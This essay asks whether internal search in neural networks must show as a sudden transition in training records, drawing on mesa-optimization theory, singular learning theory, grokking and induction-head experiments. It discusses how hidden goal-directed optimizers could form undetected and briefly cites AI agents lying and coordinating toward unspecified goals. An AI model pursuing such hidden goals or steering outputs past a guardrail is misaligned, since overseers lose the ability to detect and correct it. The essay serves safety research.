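# Must internal search in a neural network appear as a detectable transition during training?

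## The inference from smooth training to the absence of search

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, so the people who train a network know what they trained it to do but often not how the finished network does it. It may apply learned rules of thumb. It may also run an internal search, in which it generates candidate answers, predicts how each would turn out, and picks the best. The difference matters to people who worry that AI systems will acquire unintended goals, because a network that searches could be searching for ways to bring about something its makers never asked for.

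Looking inside a large network to determine whether it performs search is hard, so a tempting shortcut is to look at its training history instead. If nothing sudden happened during training, perhaps the network contains no search. This argument assumes that search is an intricate mechanism that can only appear suddenly, and that measurements taken during training would detect its appearance.

### What training does and what it leaves behind

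Training repeats one short cycle a great many times. The network takes in a batch of examples and produces a prediction for each. The training program compares each prediction with the correct answer, and Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the difference as the loss for that example. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the loss, and the program moves the weight slightly in the direction that helps:

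new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure, called gradient descent, responds only to the slope at the current weights, so whether a half-built mechanism would become useful ten thousand steps later has no effect on the current update. Much of the dispute about search stems from this fact.

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment of training. Checkpoints let engineers resume an interrupted run or go back to the version that performed best, according to Envisioning's glossary entry *Checkpoint*. Engineers save them at fixed intervals or when a metric they monitor triggers a save. The checkpoints and the logged measurements together make up the training record. The most familiar of these measurements is the aggregate loss, the network's prediction error averaged over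 all the test data.

### Heuristics and internal search

Suppose a network receives a picture of a maze and must output a path to the exit. It could learn a turn rule that, at every junction, takes the corridor pointing toward the exit. This is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of the input straight to an output without comparing alternatives. (The word often has a broader meaning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, calls any domain-specific rule of thumb a heuristic, including the rules that a search program uses to judge positions.) The network could instead learn to trace several routes, predict where each one leads, drop the dead ends and output the shortest of the rest. This is internal search, which is computation inside a network that generates candidate actions or answers, evaluates them by their predicted results, and selects among them.

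Both methods can produce the same path on mazes where the corridor facing the exit is always the right one, so no test of outputs on those mazes will distinguish them. Their paths differ when that corridor is a dead end.

Some real networks search, and others use heuristics. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, cites work that found learned search in networks trained on synthetic tasks, look-ahead in chess, and planning in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It also cites work that found networks doing arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics, though arithmetic seems to need a proper algorithm. So the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to the method a network uses.

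The usual definition in the safety literature is a little stricter than the one above, which does not require the objective to be explicit. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Some researchers would loosen the definition further and treat search as a matter of degree. Both the stricter definition and the one above concern a system's structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself runs no search.

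Why would training produce search at all, if heuristics are available? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. A task comes in N versions, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It costs f(x) of that budget to build a network that can itself do x bits of optimization each time it runs, and the remainder goes into ready-made heuristics spread across the N versions. Each version then receives, in total,

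(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Adding one bit of internal search lowers the first term by roughly f′(x)/N and raises the second by 1, so it pays as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. With few versions, heuristics are the better investment; with millions, search probably is. The assumptions are crude, as Hubinger and colleagues say themselves. They also argue that variety may not be needed. For a single long maze, a list of every turn takes more space to write down than a general path-finding procedure, so a training process biased toward short descriptions might arrive at the path-finder having seen only one maze.

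### What "goal-directed" adds

Search is goal-directed only when its evaluation ranks some outcomes in the world above others. The maze network ranks routes by length, and nothing in its computation depends on whether anyone walks the path it outputs. Similarly, a network that searches for a proof of a theorem ranks valid proofs above invalid ones, but it need not rank states of the world.

This follows, with a narrower application, an account by researchers at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that works on AI without goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a goal-directed agent as one "preferring one environmental outcome to another, all else being equal". A chess engine qualifies, since it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained in the standard way does not, but they say that a classifier whose designers give one class double weight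 does have a preference. This last example counts against inferring "no goals" from "no search", because such a classifier need not search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

An argument that a network contains no search therefore does not by itself show that the network has no goals. It would still be useful, because people worry most about systems that work out new ways to reach an outcome in situations their training never covered, and a fixed set of heuristics seems unlikely to do that well.

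### Who wants the inference

This inference would be most obviously useful to people designing AI systems meant to predict without acting. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine, in practice a neural network, that uses those theories to give probabilities for answers to questions. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm and blocks it if so. A guardrail with hidden goals would do more harm than having no guardrail. The general worry is no longer hypothetical, since Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) points to recent incidents in which AI agents coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified.

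In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues consider whether agency could emerge anyway, and answer partly with a simplicity argument. Their system gives longer theories exponentially lower prior probability, so ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable before any data come in. They add that the threat needs more research. Fornasiere and colleagues place the problem between the start and end of training. The network starts with random weights, which are very unlikely to encode a coherent goal, and training aims at an ideal predictor that has none, but training might happen to instil goals along the way.

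The fullest treatment is Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call unintended goal-directed behaviour "implicit agency" and warn that it "may not even be detectable through the system's stated outputs". Their main theorem covers every step t of training:

probability that the Predictor is dangerous at step t ≤ C × R

A dangerous Predictor is one whose deployment, even behind the guardrail, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because the training signal never depends on a prediction's effects in the world. But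 nobody can compute either number directly. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of loss, but they could not establish the claim on their own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, accordingly describes a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

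Bengio and colleagues do not rule out that the Predictor's weights could contain an "inner optimizer" that produces coherent explanations while steering the outputs that matter for safety. They argue that such steering would require the kind of coordinated error their theorem treats as rare. There is some reason to take the worry seriously for a predictor in particular, because a Scientist AI has to forecast the behavior of other AI systems and of people, who plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize.

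The designers have a theoretical argument and would like evidence from an actual trained network. A smooth training record seems to provide it, and engineers keep such records anyway. Bengio and colleagues do not infer the absence of search from smooth training, but the inference would be useful to someone defending such a system.

A related research programme makes the inference from smooth training to the absence of search look more natural than it is. The 2023 agenda *Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed studying networks through the sudden changes that occur as they train. In the best case, researchers would spot the formation of something dangerous, such as deceptiveness, and intervene or abort the run. That plan infers a new structure from a detected change. Inferring that no new structure has formed because no change was detected needs a much stronger premise. The agenda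 is useful if a fair share of important structures form suddenly, but the inference from smooth training fails if even one kind of search can form gradually. The agenda lists as a possible failure that most structures turn out to arise gradually, "with no particular discrete marker of the change". Search could be one of those structures, in which case smooth training would not show that it is absent.

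### The four steps

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. Internal search forms in a network only through a transition, meaning a change in behaviour or internal structure that takes up a small part of training.
2. If such a transition had occurred, the training record would show it.
3. The training record shows no transition.
4. Therefore no internal search formed.

The argument concerns search that a network carries out in its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). It doesn't cover two other kinds of search. A language model can search in writing, by listing options and weighing them in text before it answers. Ordinary software can also search on a network's behalf. The strongest chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss used a hand-written tree search, with the network supplying only learned heuristics.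 Scientist AI would use both text and code, with explanations in natural language and any agency in auditable code around the Predictor. People can't read weights the way they read text and code, which is why someone might turn to the training record.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three steps must accept the fourth. Step 3 can be checked against the training record once the parties agree on what counts as a "transition", which they often do not. Whether the conclusion holds depends mostly on steps 1 and 2.

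The best support for Step 1, a claim about learning, also comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They point out that gradient descent can reach an algorithm only along a path of roughly steady improvement, and that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves. This suggests that performance would stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly. But if gradient descent has trouble reaching mechanisms that don't help until they are mostly built, the search it does build may be of a kind that improves performance even when incomplete, and so could develop gradually.

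Step 2 is a claim about measurement, and it can be false even when step 1 is true. In the maze network, for example, the turn rule might give the wrong path on one test maze in a thousand, and route comparison might replace it within 200 training steps (these numbers are invented). The change inside the network would be abrupt, but average accuracy could rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the engineers saved checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, they might have no copy from during the change. The training record would then look smooth even though the network had learned to search.

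Step 1 can also fail when step 2 is true. Suppose the network first learns to look one junction ahead, then two, then three. Each skill develops gradually and slightly reduces the network's mistakes. This network also searches, but even a perfect record of its training, with a checkpoint at every step and a measurement of every internal part, would show only gradual change. Better measurements would have corrected the inference in the previous case, but here there is no transition to detect.

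## Deciding what counts as a transition

Whether a training record shows a transition (step 3 of the inference) depends on what "transition" means. Researchers use "transition" and "phase transition" for at least four different things, and a training run can have one without another.

### Four meanings

In the loosest sense, a transition is an S-shaped curve, in which some measure barely moves for a while, then changes quickly, then levels off. The flat stretch before the quick change is called a plateau. (Loss falls as a network improves, so its S is backwards.) An S-shaped change isn't necessarily sudden, since the steep part can take up half of training.

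People also speak of a transition when a score passes a threshold. Suppose engineers decide that a network "can" solve mazes once it solves 95% of them. Any score that starts below 95% and ends above it will appear as a sudden step on a pass-or-fail chart, however slowly it rises, so the step is almost no evidence of a sudden change.

For internal search, the most important meaning of "transition" is a reorganisation of internal structure, as when one mechanism takes over from another. Such a transition is also the hardest kind to observe, because it requires measuring the weights or activations as well as the outputs. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post from March 2024, describes such changes in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In one stage, the network learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. In two later stages,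 many of the weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale activations, went to zero, and its encoding of position collapsed into a simpler form. Internal changes can also begin together without finishing quickly. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge et al. (2026) found that most of a language model's features begin to form around one point in training, while more complex patterns emerge later.

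The strictest meaning of "transition" comes from physics. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase as a range of conditions over which a system's properties change fairly smoothly. In a phase transition, the system changes from one phase to another as some control variable, such as temperature, varies. Physicists track the transition with an order parameter, a measure of the particular regularity that forms. For a freezing liquid, this could be how closely neighbouring particles match the hexagonal pattern of a crystal.

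Bayesian statistics has its own version, in which the control variable is the amount of data. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all possible sets and shifts that probability as data come in. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, gives each region of possible weights a cost called its free energy, which is approximately

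nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss of the best weights in the region, and λ is the region's learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. λ is low when the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss. The learner concentrates its probability on the region with the lowest free energy.

Suppose region A is simple and region B is more accurate, with a loss lower by 0.01 but a learning coefficient higher by 5 (these numbers are invented). B becomes more probable than A once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about n = 4,170 examples. At 3,700 examples the odds favour A by about 60 to 1, and at 4,700 they favour B by more than 110 to 1. The phase transition is this shift of probability from A to B over a fairly short range of n.

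That calculation describes an ideal learner given more and more data, not a network changing over training steps. Gradient descent moves a single set of weights along a single path. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* therefore treats the scientific status of phase transitions during training as unclear, since in physics it makes no sense to speak of a phase transition in an individual particle. Watching one run is thus not enough to establish whether a phase transition in the strict sense occurred.

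These meanings can place a transition at different points in the same training run. In the maze network from the previous section, the switch to route comparison hardly showed in average accuracy. Suppose that before the switch, accuracy had climbed steadily from 60% to 99.9% over 50,000 steps as the turn rule improved. The run would then also contain a threshold jump where accuracy crossed the 95% pass mark, though nothing inside the network reorganised at that point. A developer looking only at accuracy could truthfully report a transition at the pass mark and none at the switch.

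### The developmental interpretability hypothesis

Even the researchers who built a programme around sudden changes have not claimed that important structure always forms suddenly. In July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* denied that all of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in phase transitions. Its working hypothesis was that "enough emerges this way to make phase transitions a valid organizing principle" for research, and it made testing that hypothesis an immediate priority.

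The hypothesis could fail in at least two ways. Important structures might mostly form gradually, as the previous section noted. Or transitions might occur almost constantly in some part of the weights, with no good way to tell which ones are important. Step 3 of the inference would then almost never be true, and a developer who reported a run without transitions would only have shown that the measurements were too coarse to detect them.

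The agenda also includes the bolder conjecture that most of what researchers call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. The argument is that the two have a common cause in the shape of the loss landscape, meaning how loss varies across all possible weights. This shape affects both the path of gradient descent and the regions to which a Bayesian learner assigns more probability. Researchers had worked out the details by hand for one toy model. A later review posted under the agenda called the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and gradient descent a missing piece of the theory, partly because ideal Bayesian inference requires too much computation.

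### The dispute over realistic networks

The research organisation Timaeus was set up to pursue this approach. Its launch post, *Announcing Timaeus* (October 2023), says the strongest criticism the founders know of is that nobody has shown how common phase transitions are, or whether they are a good target for alignment work.

A commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur at all in training networks larger than toy models. The commenter wrote that S-shaped loss curves clearly occur, but that a phase transition in the strict sense also requires a change in which configuration minimises some quantity like energy. The commenter thought the formation of induction heads, components that help a language model continue repeated patterns, probably produces an S-shaped curve in some cases, but likely because several components have to develop together, without any change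 of minimum.

Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established the research agenda, replied by distinguishing two kinds of transition. One is the Bayesian kind described above, and the other, which he called dynamical, concerns the path of a single training run. A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the loss has no slope in any direction, so gradient descent slows down nearby. In a dynamical transition, one critical point strongly influences the path for some time, and then another does. In the clearest cases, the loss has two plateaus with a drop between them. Larger networks may have no clear plateau, though Murfet thought the description could still be reasonable for them.

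Murfet then considered when a dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition. He argued that, with enough data, the only real obstacle is the requirement that the learning coefficient be higher near the second critical point than near the first. This holds for regions A and B in the calculation above, where the learner moves to a more accurate but more complex region. Researchers can estimate and compare the two coefficients even when they can't produce a proof. Murfet and his collaborators had done this for a toy model of superposition, a small network that stores more features than it has neurons. He conceded that Bayesian phase transitions were not yet established for realistic networks, though he thought people could be "reasonably confident they exist".

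The commenter seems to have been right about the evidence at the time, and Murfet mostly agreed. The commenter ended by asking people who use the term "phase transition" to say whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise. This would also help in judging claims about search, because showing what changed inside the network takes more evidence than the shape of a loss curve.

A second exchange under the same post bears more directly on search. Another commenter worried that a transition detector would fire all the time. One of the researchers who had worked on the superposition model replied that transitions probably vary in scale and that large ones are easier to find. The onset of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the input, is a large transition because it changes how the whole network computes. Storing features in superposition is a small one,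 and small ones need more sophisticated tools. The researcher added that the programme could fail if all the transitions that matter for alignment turn out to be small and therefore take a great deal of resources to study.

Nobody knows where the formation of search would fall on this scale. If it is a small transition, the absence of a large one is no evidence that search hasn't formed. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* described phase transitions as easy to find, at least in principle, because some measurable quantities change so sharply. Two posts from October 2023 are more cautious. *Announcing Timaeus* warns that simple measurements may miss transitions, and *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* expects them to be common but "hidden" in larger models. Murfet has also described training and test performance as lagging indicators of phase transitions, and said that in the group's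 limited experience the learning coefficient shows earlier that one is underway.

### Where the developers stand now

The researchers soon grew more confident that the programme was workable. In February 2024 Timaeus reported that its first four months of research had significantly reduced its uncertainty about whether structure forms in phase transitions and whether those transitions can be detected. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses estimates of the learning coefficient to divide the training of a transformer language model into discrete stages, and connects these stages to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

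This is good evidence that the coefficient picks up real developments, but a stage is not the same as a transition. A stage can last for much of training, and a network could pass slowly from one stage to the next. A developer who finds stages in a run has learned something about the order in which structure formed, but would still need to measure how quickly each part formed.

Since then the emphasis seems to have moved from cataloguing transitions toward a broader theory of learning. In a December 2025 seminar listed by Timaeus, its director Jesse Hoogland presented singular learning theory as a way to connect interpretability with generalisation theory and the geometry of the loss landscape. In 2026 the Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch in June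 under its first name, Sequent.

Resolution's founders write that the theory might provide "the knobs", meaning knowledge of when to intervene in training, but not the right settings for them. They also say that a very complete theory of deep learning would trivially solve certain alignment problems, for instance if it could rule out some outcomes by understanding the training data and optimization process. Inferring the absence of search from a smooth training record is an attempt to rule out an outcome in roughly this way. The founders describe the understanding of deep learning as unfinished and say they are not aiming to complete it.

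### How a measure can manufacture suddenness

A real change may not show up in the chosen measure, and the measure can also jump when the underlying skill is improving steadily.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the network gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If it gets credit only when all ten steps are right, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
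| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If p rises at a constant rate, the success rate, p¹⁰, stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. It rises more than 300 times as fast at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5, although the network is learning at the same pace. If p instead rises fastest at the start and ever more slowly afterwards, p¹⁰ follows a full S-shape, with a plateau, a steep section and a levelling off. The steepest point is at p = 0.9.

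Two examiners testing the same checkpoints could also date the apparent jump quite differently. On a fifty-step task, a network with 95% accuracy per step completes the whole task under 8% of the time, and it reaches 60% only when its accuracy per step is about 99%.

This reasoning became prominent in a debate about emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as developers increase a model's size, data or computing power. According to Lubana and colleagues' summary, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these abilities are an artefact of poorly defined, discontinuous metrics and that the models themselves improve continuously. The argument was a useful corrective, and the table shows why it is persuasive, but later work found some jumps that were not artefacts.

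The natural test is to replace the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one and see whether the jump remains. For example, if a language model has to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, an examiner can record how much probability it assigns to the right sentence instead of only whether it chose correctly. Lubana and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 in which continuous measures also improved suddenly, just as the model learned a new capability. They conclude that this undermines the claim that emergent capabilities are merely an artefact of evaluation.

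Their own experiment used an artificial language, so they knew exactly what the network had to learn. The language had a grammar and rules about which words could go together (a man can walk, but a telephone can't). It contained 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. They trained a small transformer on a constant supply of new sentences, so more training always meant more data. The network had to generate sentences, unscramble sentences, and build sentences from given words. For unscrambling, they recorded whether the whole sentence was right and how many of its words were right, which correspond to p¹⁰ and p in the example above.

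Several measures jumped at about the same time, as the network learned the grammar and the word constraints. Lubana and colleagues also built a mathematical model based on percolation, in which a network of random links suddenly becomes connected once there are enough of them. The model predicted how the point of sudden improvement would shift when they changed the language. A scoring artefact would not obviously produce all of this, so at least some sudden improvements seem to reflect a real change in what the network has learned. But this was a small network learning an artificial language, so it is weak evidence of how common such changes are elsewhere.

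Schaeffer's argument weakens step 1 of the inference about search, because some of the sudden abilities that make abrupt formation seem typical may have developed gradually. But it doesn't support step 2, because an all-or-nothing score can also hide a real jump. If a network always fails the last two steps of a ten-step task and then abruptly masters one of them, its score is zero both before and after the change.

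### Training settings can create or remove jumps

How abrupt a change looks on a graph also depends on the horizontal axis. If engineers raise the step size η tenfold halfway through a run, the weights move roughly as far in a tenth of the steps, and a gradual change can look abrupt. Lowering η spreads an abrupt change over more steps. If η is too large, training can become unstable, and the loss can spike and recover without the network learning anything new.

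Some reported jumps might disappear under better settings. One check is to plot the measure against the distance the weights have moved instead of the number of steps. If the jump remains, a change in step size does not fully explain it. The same check is worth running on a smooth curve, since a low learning rate may be the only reason it is smooth.

Even with fixed settings, the scale of the training-step axis affects how sudden a change looks. In a run of 100,000 steps, a change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 takes up 1% of a linear axis but 6% of a logarithmic one, which gives equal space to each tenfold increase in steps.

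### What a claim has to specify

A claim that a run contained no transition has to specify the measure, the time resolution and the size of change that would have counted, which "nothing sudden happened" does not. A judge could check this claim about the maze network: "Accuracy on mazes where the turn rule fails, tested every 100 steps, never rose by more than 5 percentage points within 1,000 steps."

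In the invented run, this claim is false, because accuracy on those mazes rises from zero to nearly 100% within 200 steps when route comparison takes over, but the same claim about accuracy on all mazes is true. Engineers who tested the network only every 10,000 steps could not make the claim about those mazes.

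## Checking whether search needs parts that work only together

Step 1 of the inference is that internal search can form only through a transition. The best argument for this step starts with the four parts a search mechanism must contain: a generator of candidates, a predictor of their results, an evaluator and a selector.

Each part seems useless without the rest. In the maze network, an evaluator that gives higher scores to short routes to the exit can't help until a predictor can identify which routes get there. Scoring ten routes doesn't improve the output unless a selector uses the scores. Gradient descent doesn't select changes for their later usefulness, so it wouldn't favor building a predictor in a network with no working evaluator, or the reverse. On this view, all four parts would grow very slowly while they are all weak, and quickly once each is good enough to make the others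 useful.

Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from mechanisms simpler than search.

### Grokking, and why it is probably not the mechanism

When some small networks learn modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2), they get almost all of the training problems right early in training. Their accuracy on problems they haven't seen stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. This delayed jump is called grokking.

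As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, these networks first memorise answers. During the plateau, they gradually build a circuit (a group of components that work together) that computes the answers with trigonometry. Test accuracy jumps when this circuit takes over and training removes the memorised answers. The usual explanation is that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the circuit because it achieves the same performance with smaller weights.

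A 2022 post, *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, extends this account to search. ("Mesa-optimizer" is Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer.) Suppose a network has memorised an excellent policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, for some complicated environment. Memorising is easy for gradient descent because it can proceed one small change at a time, while a general solution needs coordinated circuits. But an optimizer that plans may be much simpler than a huge memorised policy. The post's author argues that it will take over in any set of situations where it gives the same answers and

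complexity of the memorised policy there > complexity of the optimizer + complexity of specifying when to use it

This explains why training would keep an optimizer once it existed. It does much less to explain how the optimizer's parts first come together, since in the post the circuit simply "bubbles up". The takeover it describes is also fairly gradual, with the optimizer handling a few easy situations at first and gaining control of more as it improves. Even if this account is right, search could appear suddenly and then take a long time to affect most of the network's behaviour.

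A commenter under the post disputed the mechanism, pointing out that the set-ups that produce grokking differ materially from the training of large language models. The delay before networks generalise also depends on the set-up. In one paper the commenter cited, networks often generalised immediately when the researchers limited the size of the weights. Barez and colleagues say that current studies have not shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale training.

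The commenter took grokking as a sign of a broader pattern, in which simple, general solutions often exist but "require many components of the network to align". This seems right, and it is the part of the argument that matters for search. The need for alignment could slow the formation of a mechanism in any network, whereas grokking requires a memorised solution that performs well on the training data.

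### Why parts that multiply are slow to start

The reply recommended a toy model that isolates this effect. Its simplest version has k parts, and a number x measures how well each part works. Performance depends on the product of these numbers, which should equal 1:

loss = ½(1 − x₁x₂…x_k)²

The slope of this loss with respect to x₁ is −(1 − x₁x₂…x_k) × (x₂…x_k). The push that gradient descent gives to one part is therefore proportional to the product of all the others. If every part starts at the same value u, they stay equal, and with small steps

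du/dt = u^(k−1) (1 − u^k)

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size η. The first factor is the help each part gets from the others. The second is the remaining error, which slows learning as the product approaches 1. This slowing is called saturation.

Ignoring saturation, each part takes time ln(1/u₀) to grow from a starting value u₀ to 1 when k = 2, and (u₀^−(k−2) − 1)/(k − 2) when k is 3 or more. The last two columns below include saturation and start each part at 0.1.

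| Parts | Time from 0.1 to 1, ignoring saturation | Time from 0.01 to 1, ignoring saturation | Time until the product reaches 0.1 | Time for the product to go from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 49.5 | about 5,000 | 48.6 | 1.8 |

With a step size of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps, so four parts starting at a strength of 0.1 need about 50,000 steps. Over roughly the first three quarters of those steps, each part doubles in strength from 0.1 to 0.2, but the loss falls by only 0.3%.

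Adding parts mostly lengthens the plateau before the rise. The rise itself takes about 2 time units however many parts there are, so it looks abrupt only when the plateau is long. With two parts, the rise takes up about two thirds of the time needed to reach 0.9, which hardly counts as a transition, but with four it takes up less than 4%.

Now suppose the losses of the parts add, so that the total is ½(1 − x₁)² + ½(1 − x₂)² and so on. Each part then follows dx/dt = 1 − x independently of the others and goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units of time. The loss falls fastest at the very start, so even a mechanism with a hundred such parts would have no plateau.

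In the previous section, steady learning on a ten-step task looked sudden only because the all-or-nothing score was a product. Here the product is in the loss that gradient descent minimizes, so the learning itself is slow and then fast.

The same arithmetic holds in some real networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives how long a network stays on its first plateau when the weights in r of its layers start at a small size ε and the rest at ordinary size. The time doesn't depend on ε if one layer starts small, grows as log(1/ε) if two do, and grows as ε^−(r−2) if three or more do. These are the growth rates in the table, with layers in place of parts. The total number of layers affects only the constants. For search, this suggests counting only the parts that start out weak. There could be fewer than four of these if the network has already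 learned a predictor for some other purpose.

The theorem covers only targets that have some simple correlation with the input. The correct turn in a maze may have no such correlation if nothing about the junction itself reveals which corridor leads to the exit. In that case, the theorem can't be used to predict how long the plateau would last.

### When the plateau disappears

The scale of a network's starting weights can determine whether its loss plateaus during training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) compares three ways of scaling these weights in networks whose layers only multiply and add. In one, which keeps wide networks close to their starting weights, the loss falls steadily with no plateau. In another, plateaus appear and get longer as the network gets wider. A developer could therefore remove a plateau by scaling the starting weights differently, without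 changing the task or the number of layers.

The toy model has another limit, which its designers found when they replaced the single numbers with vectors. This version has to reproduce a matrix, a grid of numbers, by multiplying pairs of learned vectors. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. A multiplication table has rank 1 because each entry is the row's number times the column's number. A 100-by-100 matrix has full rank if it needs 100 patterns.

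With a target of rank 1, the loss fell a little as the random starting vectors shrank, then levelled off, then dropped. The plateau was longer at rank 10 and absent at rank 100. At rank 100, there are so many vectors that their random starting values already overlap substantially with the target, so the loss has a useful slope from the start. The vectors also learn at different speeds, so their separate drops merge into one smooth decline.

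But according to a comment under the write-up, the plateau returned at rank 100 in every example tried when the experimenter switched to Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight. The experimenter guessed that Adam makes the vectors learn at more similar rates, so that more of them compete to represent the same pattern. These were a handful of runs on a toy problem, but they make it risky to predict from rank alone whether a network will have a plateau.

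It isn't clear whether search is more like the rank-1 or the rank-100 case. A network that learns one all-purpose route planner has a narrow target, and the planner's parts would have to align with each other. A network that learns dozens of small planners for different kinds of maze might acquire them at different times, with no visible jump in its average performance.

### Induction heads

The best evidence that coordination causes real transitions comes from induction heads. These are a kind of attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. It depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which marks each word with the word before it. The induction head then finds a word marked "Mrs" and copies it.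 Neither head seems to be much use for this purpose alone.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In those with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a window of perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage was below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) before the window and about 0.4 afterwards. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much.

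They then built one of the parts into the model's architecture. An attention head finds relevant words by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position. Ordinarily, a first-layer key describes only its own word. In the "smeared key" design, each key mixes the keys for its own word and the word before, in proportions learned during training. This does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the transition, and models with two or more layers went through it earlier than usual.

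The product model predicts an earlier transition when one part no longer has to grow from almost nothing. But the change in the one-layer models was still abrupt, which suggests that some of the remaining parts also depended on each other. Olsson and colleagues rate this experiment as weak evidence about large models, where mechanisms other than induction heads may also contribute.

Apart from a few runs on a different dataset, all of these models were trained on the same text in the same order, so a burst of repetitive text could also have caused the sudden change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes this unlikely. In that study, the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over the whole run. Influential examples from earlier or later in training worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the window where the heads form. The heads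 kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples in that window.

### Holding parts fixed during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the coordination argument more directly. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The network had to label the third image. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so it had to copy the label of the matching image. For a long time it picked one of the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

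The researchers reran training and clamped some of the network's computations, holding them at their ideal values from the first step while the rest of the network learned. They identified three interacting subcircuits. The first layer marks each label with the image before it, the second layer matches the new image to the right mark, and a copying step sends the label to the output.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
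| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | All three subcircuits | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential decline |

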